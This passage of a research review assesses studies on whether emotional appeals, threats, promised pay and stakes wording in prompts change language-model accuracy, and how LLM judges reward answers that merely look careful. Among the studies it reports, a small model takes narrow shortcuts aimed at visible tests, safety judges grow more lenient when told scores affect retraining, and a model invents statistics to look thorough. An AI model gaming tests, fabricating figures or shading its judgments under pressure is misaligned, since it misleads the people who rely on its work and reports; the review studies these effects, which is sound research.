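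### EmotionPrompt

Much of the belief that emotional appeals improve accuracy comes from EmotionPrompt, a technique Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023). They wrote 11 sentences inspired by theories of human motivation and added them to ordinary prompts. The best known is "This is very important to my career." Others told the model to take pride in its work, and one only asked for a confidence score, so the set mixes stakes wording with encouragement and instructions about effort.

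Li and colleagues tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8 percent on Instruction Induction and 115 percent on BIG-Bench. The absolute differences in score, averaged over the six models, were much smaller. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means the performance of a human expert.

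| Task set | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no worked examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

The last column uses whichever sentence scored highest, so it would show a gain even if no sentence helped. If all 11 sentences had no effect and a task's score varied by about two points between sentences by chance, the best would still beat the average by about 3.2 points, almost exactly the gap in the first row.

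Even the best-sentence score on BIG-Bench is only 17 percent above the original. The 115 percent figure may reflect ratios for individual models or tasks, which become very large when the starting score is near zero. For instance, Llama 2's average on BIG-Bench rose 26-fold, from 0.06 to 1.56 points out of 100.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the gains using the average sentence and got 4.42 percent on BIG-Bench and 2.58 percent overall. They then tested the sentences on 750 questions they had checked by hand, with six models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy rose by 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from chance. Asking the models to think step by step didn't improve accuracy either, although it lengthened GPT-4o's answers from 531 to 931 characters on average. The models may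 already have been doing whatever reasoning these questions needed.

The original results also give little support to the idea that preference training causes the gains. On the simpler tasks without worked examples, the sentences raised Vicuna's score by an average of 5.7 points, more than any other model's, and lowered GPT-4's by 1.8. Vicuna had not gone through RLHF, but its developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it could have picked up some of ChatGPT's habits.

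Li and colleagues also asked 106 people, mostly students in their early twenties, to rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions. Adding emotional sentences to the prompts raised the ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility by 10.9 percent on average. The higher ratings don't show that the answers were more correct, because the raters judged truthfulness themselves and an answer needed illustrative examples to get the top mark for performance.

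Answers can also seem more reliable because they say less. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, adding emotional sentences to the prompt raised the share of Vicuna's answers that an automatic judge scored as true from 77 to 82 percent on average. But the share it scored as informative fell from 32 to 5 percent.

### The Wharton tests

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, tested rewards and threats on a much larger scale. They compared a plain prompt with eight altered ones:

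- two promises of a tip for a correct answer, one of 1,000 dollars and one of a trillion
- three threats in case of a wrong answer: to kick a puppy, to punch the model, or to report it to HR
- the sentence "This is very important to my career!"
- an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials
- a story in which the model is an expert who needs money for a mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor was killed for not checking their work, and who will earn a billion dollars for doing well.

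Five models answered 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and 100 engineering questions with ten options each from MMLU-Pro. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, which gives 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

Five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant on GPQA, and ten of 40 were on MMLU-Pro. Chance would produce about two on each test, so some of the prompts probably affected accuracy on these questions. But 14 of the 15 significant differences came from the two Gemini models, and most were small. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no significant differences.

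Some of the differences were drops in accuracy. The shutdown email made both Gemini models score much lower on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

The cancer story produced the largest gain, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by close to 10 points. The story also included an expert role, an instruction to complete the task fully and a hint that the model should check its work, so the gain may have nothing to do with the stakes. For example, the story may have led the model to write out more of its calculations, which would help with engineering problems. Meincke and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so we can't check this explanation against their results. We also can't tell from their results whether the other prompts made answers look more careful.

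It is unclear whether "important to my career" raised or lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on GPQA. Meincke and colleagues list the comparison as baseline versus career, with a difference of −0.040. That order suggests they subtracted the career score from the baseline, which would mean the sentence raised accuracy by four percentage points, but if they subtracted the other way round, it lowered accuracy by the same amount. The p-value was 0.002, but a strict correction for 40 comparisons would raise it to 0.08.

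### Large swings on single questions

Accuracy on single questions changed much more than the averages, rising by as much as 36 points on GPQA and falling by as much as 35 on MMLU-Pro. Swings of this size are bound to occur by chance when researchers compare many questions and prompts. If a model answers a question correctly half the time whatever the prompt, and attempts it 25 times with each of two prompts, the second prompt will score at least 36 points higher in about one of every 130 comparisons.

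The GPQA test involved 7,920 such comparisons (198 questions, eight altered prompts and five models). If the models were this unsure in only a fifth of them, chance alone would produce about 12 gains and 12 losses of 36 points or more.

Meincke and colleagues call the changes on individual questions significant, but they don't estimate how many significant changes would appear by chance. They could check by rerunning the questions with the largest changes, since real effects would persist and chance ones would mostly disappear. Even real effects would be of little use without a way to predict which questions a threat would help with.

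### Emotional tone

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tried to predict this. They had GPT-4o write short openings that each expressed one of six emotions, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", and placed them before questions from six benchmarks. Few of their examples mention what depends on the answer, so the study tests emotional tone more than stakes.

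The effects were mostly small. On school arithmetic, the openings changed the accuracy of four models by between −1.8 and +0.5 points, while paraphrasing the question lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. These models already answered about 95 percent of the questions correctly, so their accuracy could not rise much. On medical questions, "extremely afraid" had much the same effect as "afraid". Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

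Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. On new questions, its choices gave more consistent gains than the average emotion did, so some effects on single questions may be predictable. But the comparison with the average can't rule out that the network only learned which one emotion worked best for each model and benchmark.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity to factual questions for GPT-4o mini. The changes in accuracy ranged from −0.1 to +2.2 percent. The largest gain came with encouragement, from 91 to 93 percent. Accuracy without any added emotion ranged from 89 to 93 percent across the comparisons, so changes this small could easily be noise. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests.

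### Promised pay and newer models

The five Wharton models all came out by April 2025. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) later tested 23 models, seven of them released in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The eight tasks, which economists use to measure how hard people work, included adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times per prompt.

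Average accuracy was 68.6 percent when the prompt promised 50 cents for each correct answer, 68.1 percent when it said there would be no pay, and 68.5 percent when it didn't mention money. Accuracy for particular models and tasks rose in some cases and fell in others, mostly by no more than two answers out of 20. Some of the p-values in the paper's tables are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the averages are so close that this hardly affects the conclusion.

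The models had plenty of room to improve on some tasks. They solved only 25 percent of the sudokus and counted the zeros correctly 27 percent of the time. However, Belotti and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and marked longer responses wrong. If the promise of pay led a model to reason longer, the limit could have cancelled any benefit.

Belotti and colleagues explain their result by saying that a model always exerts its maximum effort, because the prompt can't change how it computes. That explanation doesn't hold for models that reason before answering, since they can write more or fewer steps. The result shows only that promising pay didn't raise accuracy under these conditions.

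### When the right answer is to hold back

Care should matter more on tasks where the right response is to notice a problem. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave 11 models 291 such tasks. Some were questions with no answer, some were too ambiguous to answer without asking for clarification, and others required finding errors in a draft solution. Some prompts opened with a threat to shut down, replace or modify the model.

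On its own, a threat to the models' survival changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction, compared with a neutral prompt of similar design. The models scored between 66 and 85 percent on the plain tasks, so they had room to improve.

Kumar also tested adding an instruction that discouraged the right response. For the unanswerable questions, the instruction was to answer everything and not to refuse. Eight of the 11 models became much less accurate with it, whether or not the prompt also contained a threat. The table shows the drop in accuracy for six of the models, in percentage points, compared with the plain task.

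| Model | Instruction without a threat | Instruction with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Kumar concludes that the instruction, not the threat, causes the damage. That fits the average result, but the threat more than tripled DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss and reduced Gemini's. A threat can apparently change how strictly some models follow an instruction, even if it does nothing on its own.

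Much of the loss in accuracy comes from models following the instruction not to refuse, although Kumar describes it as a collapse in their ability to think clearly. A model that follows this instruction will get every unanswerable question wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on those questions fell from 100 to 15.7 percent when the prompt included both the threat and the instruction, while its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed.

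Even without any such order, a threat can also discourage a model from withholding an answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three recent models to label facts about people in short texts, using only the information in each text. One text reads "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". The correct label for her occupation is "cannot determine", because nothing in the text indicates what she does.

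With the standard instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation in 17.0 percent of such cases. When Wang and Song added a warning that they would check the labels against expert labels and remove inaccurate annotators, the figure rose to 25.7 percent. The increase also appeared on a separate set of names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never made this mistake, with or without the warning.

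The warning had a wider effect on gender labels, which the models could guess from a first name. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly declined to guess in 67.7 percent of cases under the standard instructions and 49.8 percent under the warning. Claude's rate fell from 86.3 to 81.0 percent, while Gemini's hardly changed.

The warning was meant to make annotators careful, but it made GPT-5.6 Luna follow the rules less well. Almost all of the model's extra facts were true of the celebrity but not supported by the text. The demand for accuracy may have led the model to supply true facts when the task required it to report that the text didn't give the information.

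### Tasks with more room for care

Extra care could do little to improve accuracy on most of these tests. If a model hasn't learned a fact, checking its answer won't supply it, and missing knowledge probably causes many of the errors on hard science questions. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, a tenth of its errors are slips, and careful checking would catch half of those slips. Accuracy would rise by only two percentage points, which most of these studies could not reliably distinguish from zero.

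Stakes wording has more room to improve answers in programming, because a program can fail in many small ways and automatic tests can find the failures. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), extremely urgent wording raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 76.6 to 80.2 percent. Putting the prompt in XML, a format that labels each part of a text, gave a similar gain, from 78.1 to 82.0 percent. Pass rates for the stronger GPT-4.1 models barely moved as the researchers added such changes.

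Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, found the opposite in a much larger test. They generated about 180,000 solutions with five open models, using prompts based on eight ways people try to influence colleagues. The tasks included repairs to real software and standalone programming problems. Prompts that applied pressure were associated with less correct and less secure code. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect that urgency will improve a program.

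Stakes might work differently when a model can see the results of its earlier choices. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether other models would solve mathematics and logic problems. In one version, the predictors bet a fictional currency on each prediction. After each round, all the predictors learned which predictions had been right, but only those that bet saw their balance change.

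The betting models were right 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.1 percent for the others, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The betting models started four points behind and finished five points ahead. Betting also made the models decide how confident they were in each prediction, so even a real gain might not come from the money. Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of praise for caution with praise for confidence is equally uncertain, because their largest accuracy difference was three answers out of 24.

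None of these studies measured correctness on long, open-ended work such as a legal memo, where a careful writer could catch a missing exception or look up a doubtful claim. The closest result is in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), where effort instructions improved the judged quality of writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. But better ratings don't show that the writing contained fewer errors.

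## Whether stakes wording makes answers look more careful

On open-ended tasks, stakes wording has made some models' answers longer and others' shorter. Directly asking for better work has a larger and more consistent effect, with models writing more, using rarer words and winning most comparisons judged by LLMs. Tasks such as essays and incident reports have no answer key, so nearly all the evidence consists of judges' scores and counts of words. This evidence can show that an answer looks more careful, but rarely whether it is more correct.

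### Rated effort

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,305 short assignments, including code, stories, summaries and holiday plans. The models did each assignment once unchanged and once with each of ten openings added. Eight openings were meant to motivate the model, for example with a promise of 1,000 dollars, a threat of punishment or an appeal to guilt. The other two were statements that the task was meaningless or that trying hard would make no difference. GPT-4o, one of the five models, then rated every answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including quality, completeness and effort.

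"Effort" here is the judge's impression of the text. The rating instructions reserve a 7 for an answer that is "exceptionally detailed, thorough, and clearly shows high engagement". A padded answer could therefore score well, and a one-line answer that solves a hard problem could score badly. The judge's ratings of effort and quality also had a correlation of 0.81, so it barely separated the two.

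Nahum and colleagues tested five models with eight motivating openings, which gave 40 combinations. The effort rating rose by a statistically significant amount in five combinations, four of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average of all seven ratings rose significantly in only one. When they pooled the results from all five models, no opening reliably raised either measure.

The threat of losing money came closest to what learned display predicts. The table compares answers without and with this threat.

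| Model | Length in tokens | Effort rating | Average of all seven ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 512 → 598 | 5.83 → 5.83 | 5.77 → 5.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 504 → 538 | 5.70 → 5.71 | 5.65 → 5.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 761 → 845 | 5.80 → 5.92 | 5.46 → 5.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 452 → 470 | 5.28 → 5.29 | 5.11 → 5.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 527 → 484 | 5.49 → 4.89 | 5.28 → 4.66 |

Four of the five models wrote more, although the paper describes the increase as consistent. The judge gave Gemini's answers higher marks for effort, but their average on the other six criteria fell from 5.41 to 5.26. This would happen if Gemini showed more effort without giving better answers, but the experiment's limit of 1,000 tokens per answer could also explain it. Gemini's answers averaged 845 tokens under the threat, so many probably hit the limit, and an answer that is cut off loses marks for completeness.

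Other stakes had the opposite effect on length. The threat of punishment shortened answers by 24 percent on average, and the promised reward shortened them by 3 percent. Yet both openings raised the models' average rating of their own motivation when Nahum and colleagues asked for one on a scale of 1 to 100. The rating rose from 75 to 87 with the threat and to 82 with the reward. If models generally wrote more whenever a prompt mentioned stakes, these answers would have been longer.

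### Stakes and effort instructions compared

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested stakes and effort instructions separately on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, or enacting one of two policies. They used these choices to fit a ranking of outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of held-out choices.

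The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a contest and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked in its top third, and the other named one from its bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcome.

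Texts written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes also did no better than texts written for a contest with no outcome attached, even when the prize was 1,000 human lives. A side test on programming problems, which have checkable solutions, gave a similar result. The models solved 57.7 percent with a high-ranked outcome, 59.5 percent with a low-ranked one and 57.3 percent with none.

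In a second experiment, every prompt promised the same good outcome, funding for care at a children's hospital. Half also ended with an appeal that stressed the importance of the contest and the need to perform well. Texts written with this appeal won 76.8 percent of the decided comparisons, and the gain was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations.

| Task | Decided comparisons won | Models with a reliable gain | Extra words | Extra rare words per 1,000 |
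|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84.0% | 7 of 7 | 17 | 10.4 |
| Grant abstracts | 80.6% | 7 of 7 | 14 | 9.7 |
| Incident reports | 80.7% | 7 of 7 | 66 | 5.7 |
| Translations | 61.8% | 4 of 7 | no notable change | no notable change |

These percentages leave out ties. If the judges had declared ties as often as in the first experiment, the effort instruction would have won 35 percent of all pairs, lost 11 percent and tied the rest. The true share of ties was probably lower because the texts differed more.

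Translations gained least. They also have the least room to get longer, because the original fixes their content, so this result would be expected if the judges' preference depended partly on length. But the original also leaves less room for better ideas, so an instruction that truly improved the writing would also have helped translations less.

The judges favoured longer texts. In the first experiment, the longer text tended to win even though the two prompts produced equally good writing on average. But a rough calculation suggests that length explains only part of the effort result. For essays, the paper's estimates imply that the extra words raised the judges' score by about 0.09. If that score runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the total lead was between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the number of ties.

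Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared samples of the texts on more specific qualities. After adjusting for word count, the researchers found deeper arguments in the essays, more concrete action items in the incident reports and more fluent translations. These could be real improvements. But the list of qualities that both improved notably and pleased the judges does not include those closest to correctness, such as accurate terms, names and numbers in translations, or a precise timeline and a specific root cause in incident reports. With at most 120 pairs per task, the comparison could have missed modest gains, and the translations may have contained few wrong numbers to begin with.

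The effort instruction combines a statement of importance with a request for better work, so its success is not evidence that stakes alone improve writing. The request seems to matter more, because changing only the promised outcome had no effect. But every prompt described a contest, so the study can't show how mentioning the contest affected the writing. It also didn't test personal appeals such as "this is important to my career".

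Other changes in wording also affected judged quality. When the prompt called a model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", its texts won 61.2 percent of decided comparisons, although the stakes were the same. When the contest would fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5 percent against those written for a contest with no prize, and three of the four kinds of text were 15 to 25 words shorter. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, and had removed outright refusals. Consequences can therefore affect how a model writes, at least when it has learned to oppose them.

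### Threats, praise and blame

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reports the largest gains, with increases of up to 1,081 percent in "analytical depth" and 1,336 percent in formal language. The study covers 3,390 answers from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini on tasks in ten fields, with five kinds of threat or pressure and a control.

Neither number measures whether the analysis was right. The score for analytical depth comes from LIWC, a program that compares the words in a text with psychological word lists. A text can score higher by using more of the listed words, even if its reasoning is poor. The other measures include length, sentence count, formality and variety of vocabulary, and none of them measures factual accuracy.

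As with EmotionPrompt's 115 percent, such large percentages may reflect tiny starting values. The headline figures are also the highest of up to 1,650 comparisons (ten fields, three models, five threats and 11 measures).

The prompt behind the 1,336 percent figure described the model as a senior expert whose reputation depended on the analysis, and called for "the thoroughness expected of your expertise level". On policy questions, this prompt nearly tripled the length of Claude's answers and lowered their certainty score by 78 percent. Longer and less certain answers look more diligent, so the study supports the claim that such prompts change appearances. It can't show whether the role, the threat to reputation or the request for thoroughness was responsible.

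One of Samancioglu's examples is a request for a Python function that sorts a list of integers. The plain request produced 89 characters of code that call Python's built-in sort. The answer grew to 1,247 characters when the request included a warning that failure could have serious consequences. The longer version used the same built-in sort but added input checks, tests, documentation and a loop that verifies the order. Input checks can be useful in a real system, but the loop rechecks the work of a function that programmers already rely on. The documentation also wrongly describes an empty list as the result of an error, when the code stops with an error message.

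In another example, the longer answer is credited with "evidence-based analysis". The answer, about a patient's right to refuse treatment, gives an 85 percent treatment success rate and a 40 percent risk of severe deterioration. The paper's sample task in medical ethics contains no such figures. If the model received that task, it invented them, which makes the answer less reliable even though the figures make it look better researched.

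Answers can also earn higher ratings without growing longer. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked people to write a toy company's public statement about health complaints with the help of GPT-4o. They then asked the model twice to improve its draft, while praising it, expressing anger, blaming it or staying neutral. Four human raters graded the improvement from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests, although the gap between blame and neutral could be due to chance.

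The length of the statements did not differ reliably between the groups, perhaps partly because the task called for about 400 words. But nobody checked the statements for errors, so the raters may have rewarded a better tone. Bernays and colleagues did not tell the raters which group a participant belonged to, but the raters also checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion, so they must have seen the praise or anger. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants for not following instructions, which could have made the groups less comparable. Praise and anger are also not statements of stakes, so this is only indirect evidence about incentive prompts.

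### The limits of LLM judges

A judge's choice between two answers depends on both what they contain and how they look. A simple model, in the same form as the formula for reward models, is

log-odds of winning = a · (difference in substance) + b · (difference in appearance)

where a and b are the weights that the judge gives to each. A win rate of 76.8 percent corresponds to log-odds of about 1.2. Better substance could account for all of that, or better appearance could. The win rate alone does not reveal the split, and an LLM judge may well have a large b, given the preferences for length and vagueness that such judges have shown in controlled comparisons.

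Some judges also respond to signs of checking. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases that imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think", significantly influenced the verdicts of judges that reason before they answer. A similar phrase in an answer to a high-stakes prompt could lead a judge to prefer that answer even if the model checked nothing. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports, however, that judges that reason first seem better at disregarding length and order. Reasoning may therefore make a judge less likely to favor padded answers but more likely to favor answers that imitate reflection.

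Some errors are also much harder for judges to catch than others. In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini had to spot altered steps in a chain of reasoning. When it missed one, its own reasoning tended to consist of affirmations such as "directly follows". It did better when the step contained concrete mathematics it could check, such as fractions or roots. Essays and legal memos contain few details that can be checked this way.

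Judges are more accurate when they are given reference material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges with the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at least 77.5 percent, while those without it reached at most 58.7 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. For an incident report, the equivalent of the source document would be the logs and a verified account of the failure, but an essay on an open question has no equivalent.

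Adding judges is a weaker remedy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges were still biased towards wordy answers, though less so, and that polling a judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. The same problem can affect a panel of different models. If all three judges in the contest experiment favoured longer texts, a majority vote would too.

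Random variation is a smaller problem for the effort result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the same comparison of two models and found that 21.2 percent of the outcomes on individual prompts changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved the score by up to four points. Variation of that size could not produce a win rate of 76.8 percent, but it is a good reason to ignore results like the 53.8 percent for high-ranked outcomes on grant abstracts.

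Stakes can also affect the judge directly. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models label the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they added a message telling the judge that low scores would lead to the judged models being retrained or permanently removed, or that high scores would lead to their release to millions of users.

The largest shift was on borderline harmful answers. A version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1 percent of them unsafe without the message and 23.3 percent when told that high scores would lead to release. Most shifts were much smaller. The paper reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency for each judge and message, but averaging the results in its full tables gives 0.3 to 2.6. Of the 72 results on the two safety benchmarks, 46 shifted towards leniency, 16 shifted towards strictness and 10 did not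 change.

Gupta and colleagues did not include a neutral message of similar length, so some of the shift may come from the added text rather than the mention of consequences. Their judges also assessed safety rather than quality. Even so, a judge that reads "my job depends on this" in a user's prompt might score the same answer differently. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the stakes from the judge, as the contest experiment did, and removing mentions of them from the answers.

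### Separating substance from appearance

A better experiment would use four versions of each task: the task alone, with a statement of stakes, with an instruction to put in effort, and with both. A fifth version with an irrelevant sentence would control for added text. The tasks should be long and have mistakes that experts can identify, such as a memo on a contract with an easily missed exception.

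One comparison should hold length constant, most simply by setting the same narrow word range in every prompt. Trimming finished answers could remove useful content or break an argument. If the effort instruction's win rate fell from 76.8 to 60 percent at equal length, the log-odds would drop from 1.2 to 0.4, so about two-thirds of the judges' preference would have depended on the extra words. That wouldn't show that the extra words were padding, since they might have included the exception that the shorter memo missed.

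Researchers would therefore also need to count correct and incorrect points. Suppose a memo written without any mention of stakes makes ten claims, nine of them correct, and a memo written for a prompt that mentions stakes makes 14 claims, 11 of them correct. The second memo contains two more correct claims, but 21 percent of its claims are wrong, compared with 10 percent in the first. A lawyer who can check every claim may still prefer the second memo, but it may leave a client who can't check any of them worse off. Experts should also list the important points before seeing any answers, so that trivial truths don't raise a model's count.

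Language models can do some of the counting. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) used an LLM to grade individual facts taken from answers, and it graded about 94 percent of those from long answers correctly. At that rate it would mislabel about one claim in a 20-claim memo. These mistakes would largely average out over many memos if the LLM were not more likely to mark a claim correct because it sounded careful.

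Human experts are still needed to catch errors that run through a whole argument. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had models write judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Close reading showed that the judgments cited laws that did not exist and applied real ones to irrelevant points. The paper warns that such texts can look legally correct to non-experts. An LLM grader's marks also differed substantially from those of the legal experts.

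*LitReview Arena* (2026) found an even clearer reversal with literature reviews. Experts ranked the reviews written by people first, but an LLM judge rated those reviews 310 for overall usefulness on a chess-style scale, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, but had trouble distinguishing sound analysis from plausible mistakes.

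The experts should not know which prompt produced an answer. They also need enough time to check it, because Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people who have only a few minutes. Such a study would be expensive. If 30 percent of plain memos contained a serious error and stakes wording reduced that to 20 percent, researchers would need about 290 memos for each version of the prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

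## Whether effort also rises where graders do not look

If preference training taught models only to look careful, mentioning stakes should mainly change the parts of a response that raters and reward models saw. It should have little effect on hidden reasoning, the quality of a model's checks, or how long an agent keeps trying after a failure. Models clearly do some useful work in places graders don't read. But the few experiments on whether incentives increase that work are small, and most varied praise, instructions or who would benefit, rather than what was at stake for the user.

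### Hidden reasoning

Ahmed and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it arithmetic and calendar problems, such as finding the day of the week for a date. One prompt praised caution and encouraged the model to hedge when unsure, while the other praised competence and encouraged confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at a medium reasoning setting and 24 times at a high one.

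| Reasoning setting | Extra hidden reasoning with caution | Correct, caution | Correct, competence | Hedged, caution | Hedged, competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 547 characters | 15 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| High | 546 characters | 19 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

With the caution prompt, the model reasoned for longer but gave shorter visible answers, which is hard to explain as a display for the reader. The paper's main text describes the measured reasoning as hidden, but its appendix defines the measure as visible step text. The main text is probably right, because all the final answers under caution were given without steps.

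The extra reasoning did not clearly improve accuracy. Accuracy was the same in both conditions at the medium setting. At the high setting, it was 79.2 percent in the caution condition and 66.7 percent in the competence condition, a difference of three correct answers. Two sets of 24 runs with the same true accuracy would differ by at least that much about 40 percent of the time. Ahmed and colleagues would have needed about 200 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

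They also report that confident errors fell from eight to four. These counts fit only the high setting, where the model gave eight wrong answers with the competence prompt and five with the caution prompt. So four of the five wrong answers under caution were confident, and at least three of the four hedges came with correct answers. The model made fewer errors in this small sample but was not noticeably better at flagging them.

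The experiment had no neutral prompt for comparison. The competence prompt encouraged concise answers, so it may have shortened the reasoning, and caution may not have lengthened it. The result shows that praise can change how much a model reasons out of sight, but it doesn't show whether stakes do, because neither prompt said that anything depended on the answer.

The paper's other arithmetic comparisons are harder to interpret because one prompt asked for steps and the other for only the answer. For example, when warned that someone would review its reasoning, the model wrote 1,296 more characters at the medium setting and 1,111 more at the high one. It got one fewer problem right at medium and two more at high. But the prompt with the warning also told the model to show its steps, which could account for all the extra text.

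### Format, fixes and hidden tests

Programming tasks let researchers compare what is easy to see in an answer with what only a test can reveal. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B 19 short programs to repair. Both the exam-like prompt and the casual one required the answer to contain only a single block of code. At the high setting, 14 answers met this requirement with the casual prompt and all 19 did with the exam-like prompt. With each prompt, eight repairs passed a check on their content.

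Learned display predicts that the format will improve and the repair will not, as happened here. However, the check only searched for expected pieces of code and never ran the programs, so it could have rejected a correct repair written another way. The casual prompt's format failures also came from explanations the model added around the code. The exam-like prompt improved compliance with the format by removing these explanations, which a reader might well take as a sign of care.

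*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) compared a model's results on visible and hidden tests under pressure. The model, a very small version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, had to write programs under impossible restrictions, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time without a loop. After the model's first attempt, Usman told it how it had done on both sets of tests and added one of eight messages. For five of those messages, the table shows how many of 20 final answers passed every test.

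| Message | Passed all visible tests | Passed all hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: give the most truthful, general answer | 1 | 1 |
| Approval: senior leaders are watching and will judge the result | 10 | 9 |
| Urgency: the system is down and real users are affected | 8 | 8 |
| Threat: the project will be cut, and only the visible tests count in this phase | 9 | 9 |
| Pressure: only the visible tests matter, and a narrow shortcut is acceptable | 8 | 5 |

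The threat included a statement that nobody was checking the hidden tests, but the model's code still passed them as often as the visible ones. If the model had worked only on what a grader would see, the hidden results should have been worse. The only clear gap, a difference of just three runs, appeared with the pressure message, which explicitly permitted a shortcut, so the model may have been following instructions.

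Usman also found signs of shortcuts in 11 of the 20 responses to the pressure message and in none of the responses to the calm one. But the count relied on phrases such as "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which also appeared in the pressure message, so a response that repeated them would have been counted even if it took no shortcut.

The higher pass rates don't show that stakes improved the work, either. No program could satisfy the restrictions, so code that passed all the hidden tests had presumably violated those restrictions. The calm message is also a poor neutral baseline, because it included a statement that the model could not meet the restriction honestly.

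### How often a check finds an error

Researchers can see what a model's checks accomplish by reading its recorded reasoning. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four open models on competition mathematics and used GPT-5 to classify each reasoning step. Steps in which a model commented on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of all steps. In one model, Qwen3-8B, between 40 and 58 percent of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and roughly 85 to 95 percent of the rechecks only confirmed it.

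A high confirmation rate doesn't mean the checks are empty, because even a perfect check will confirm 90 percent of a model's intermediate results if 90 percent are right. A better reason to suspect them is that the models commented on their own reasoning most often on one of the easier problem sets, and that rechecks made up more of these comments on easier problems. A model that directed its checks towards likely errors would probably do the opposite.

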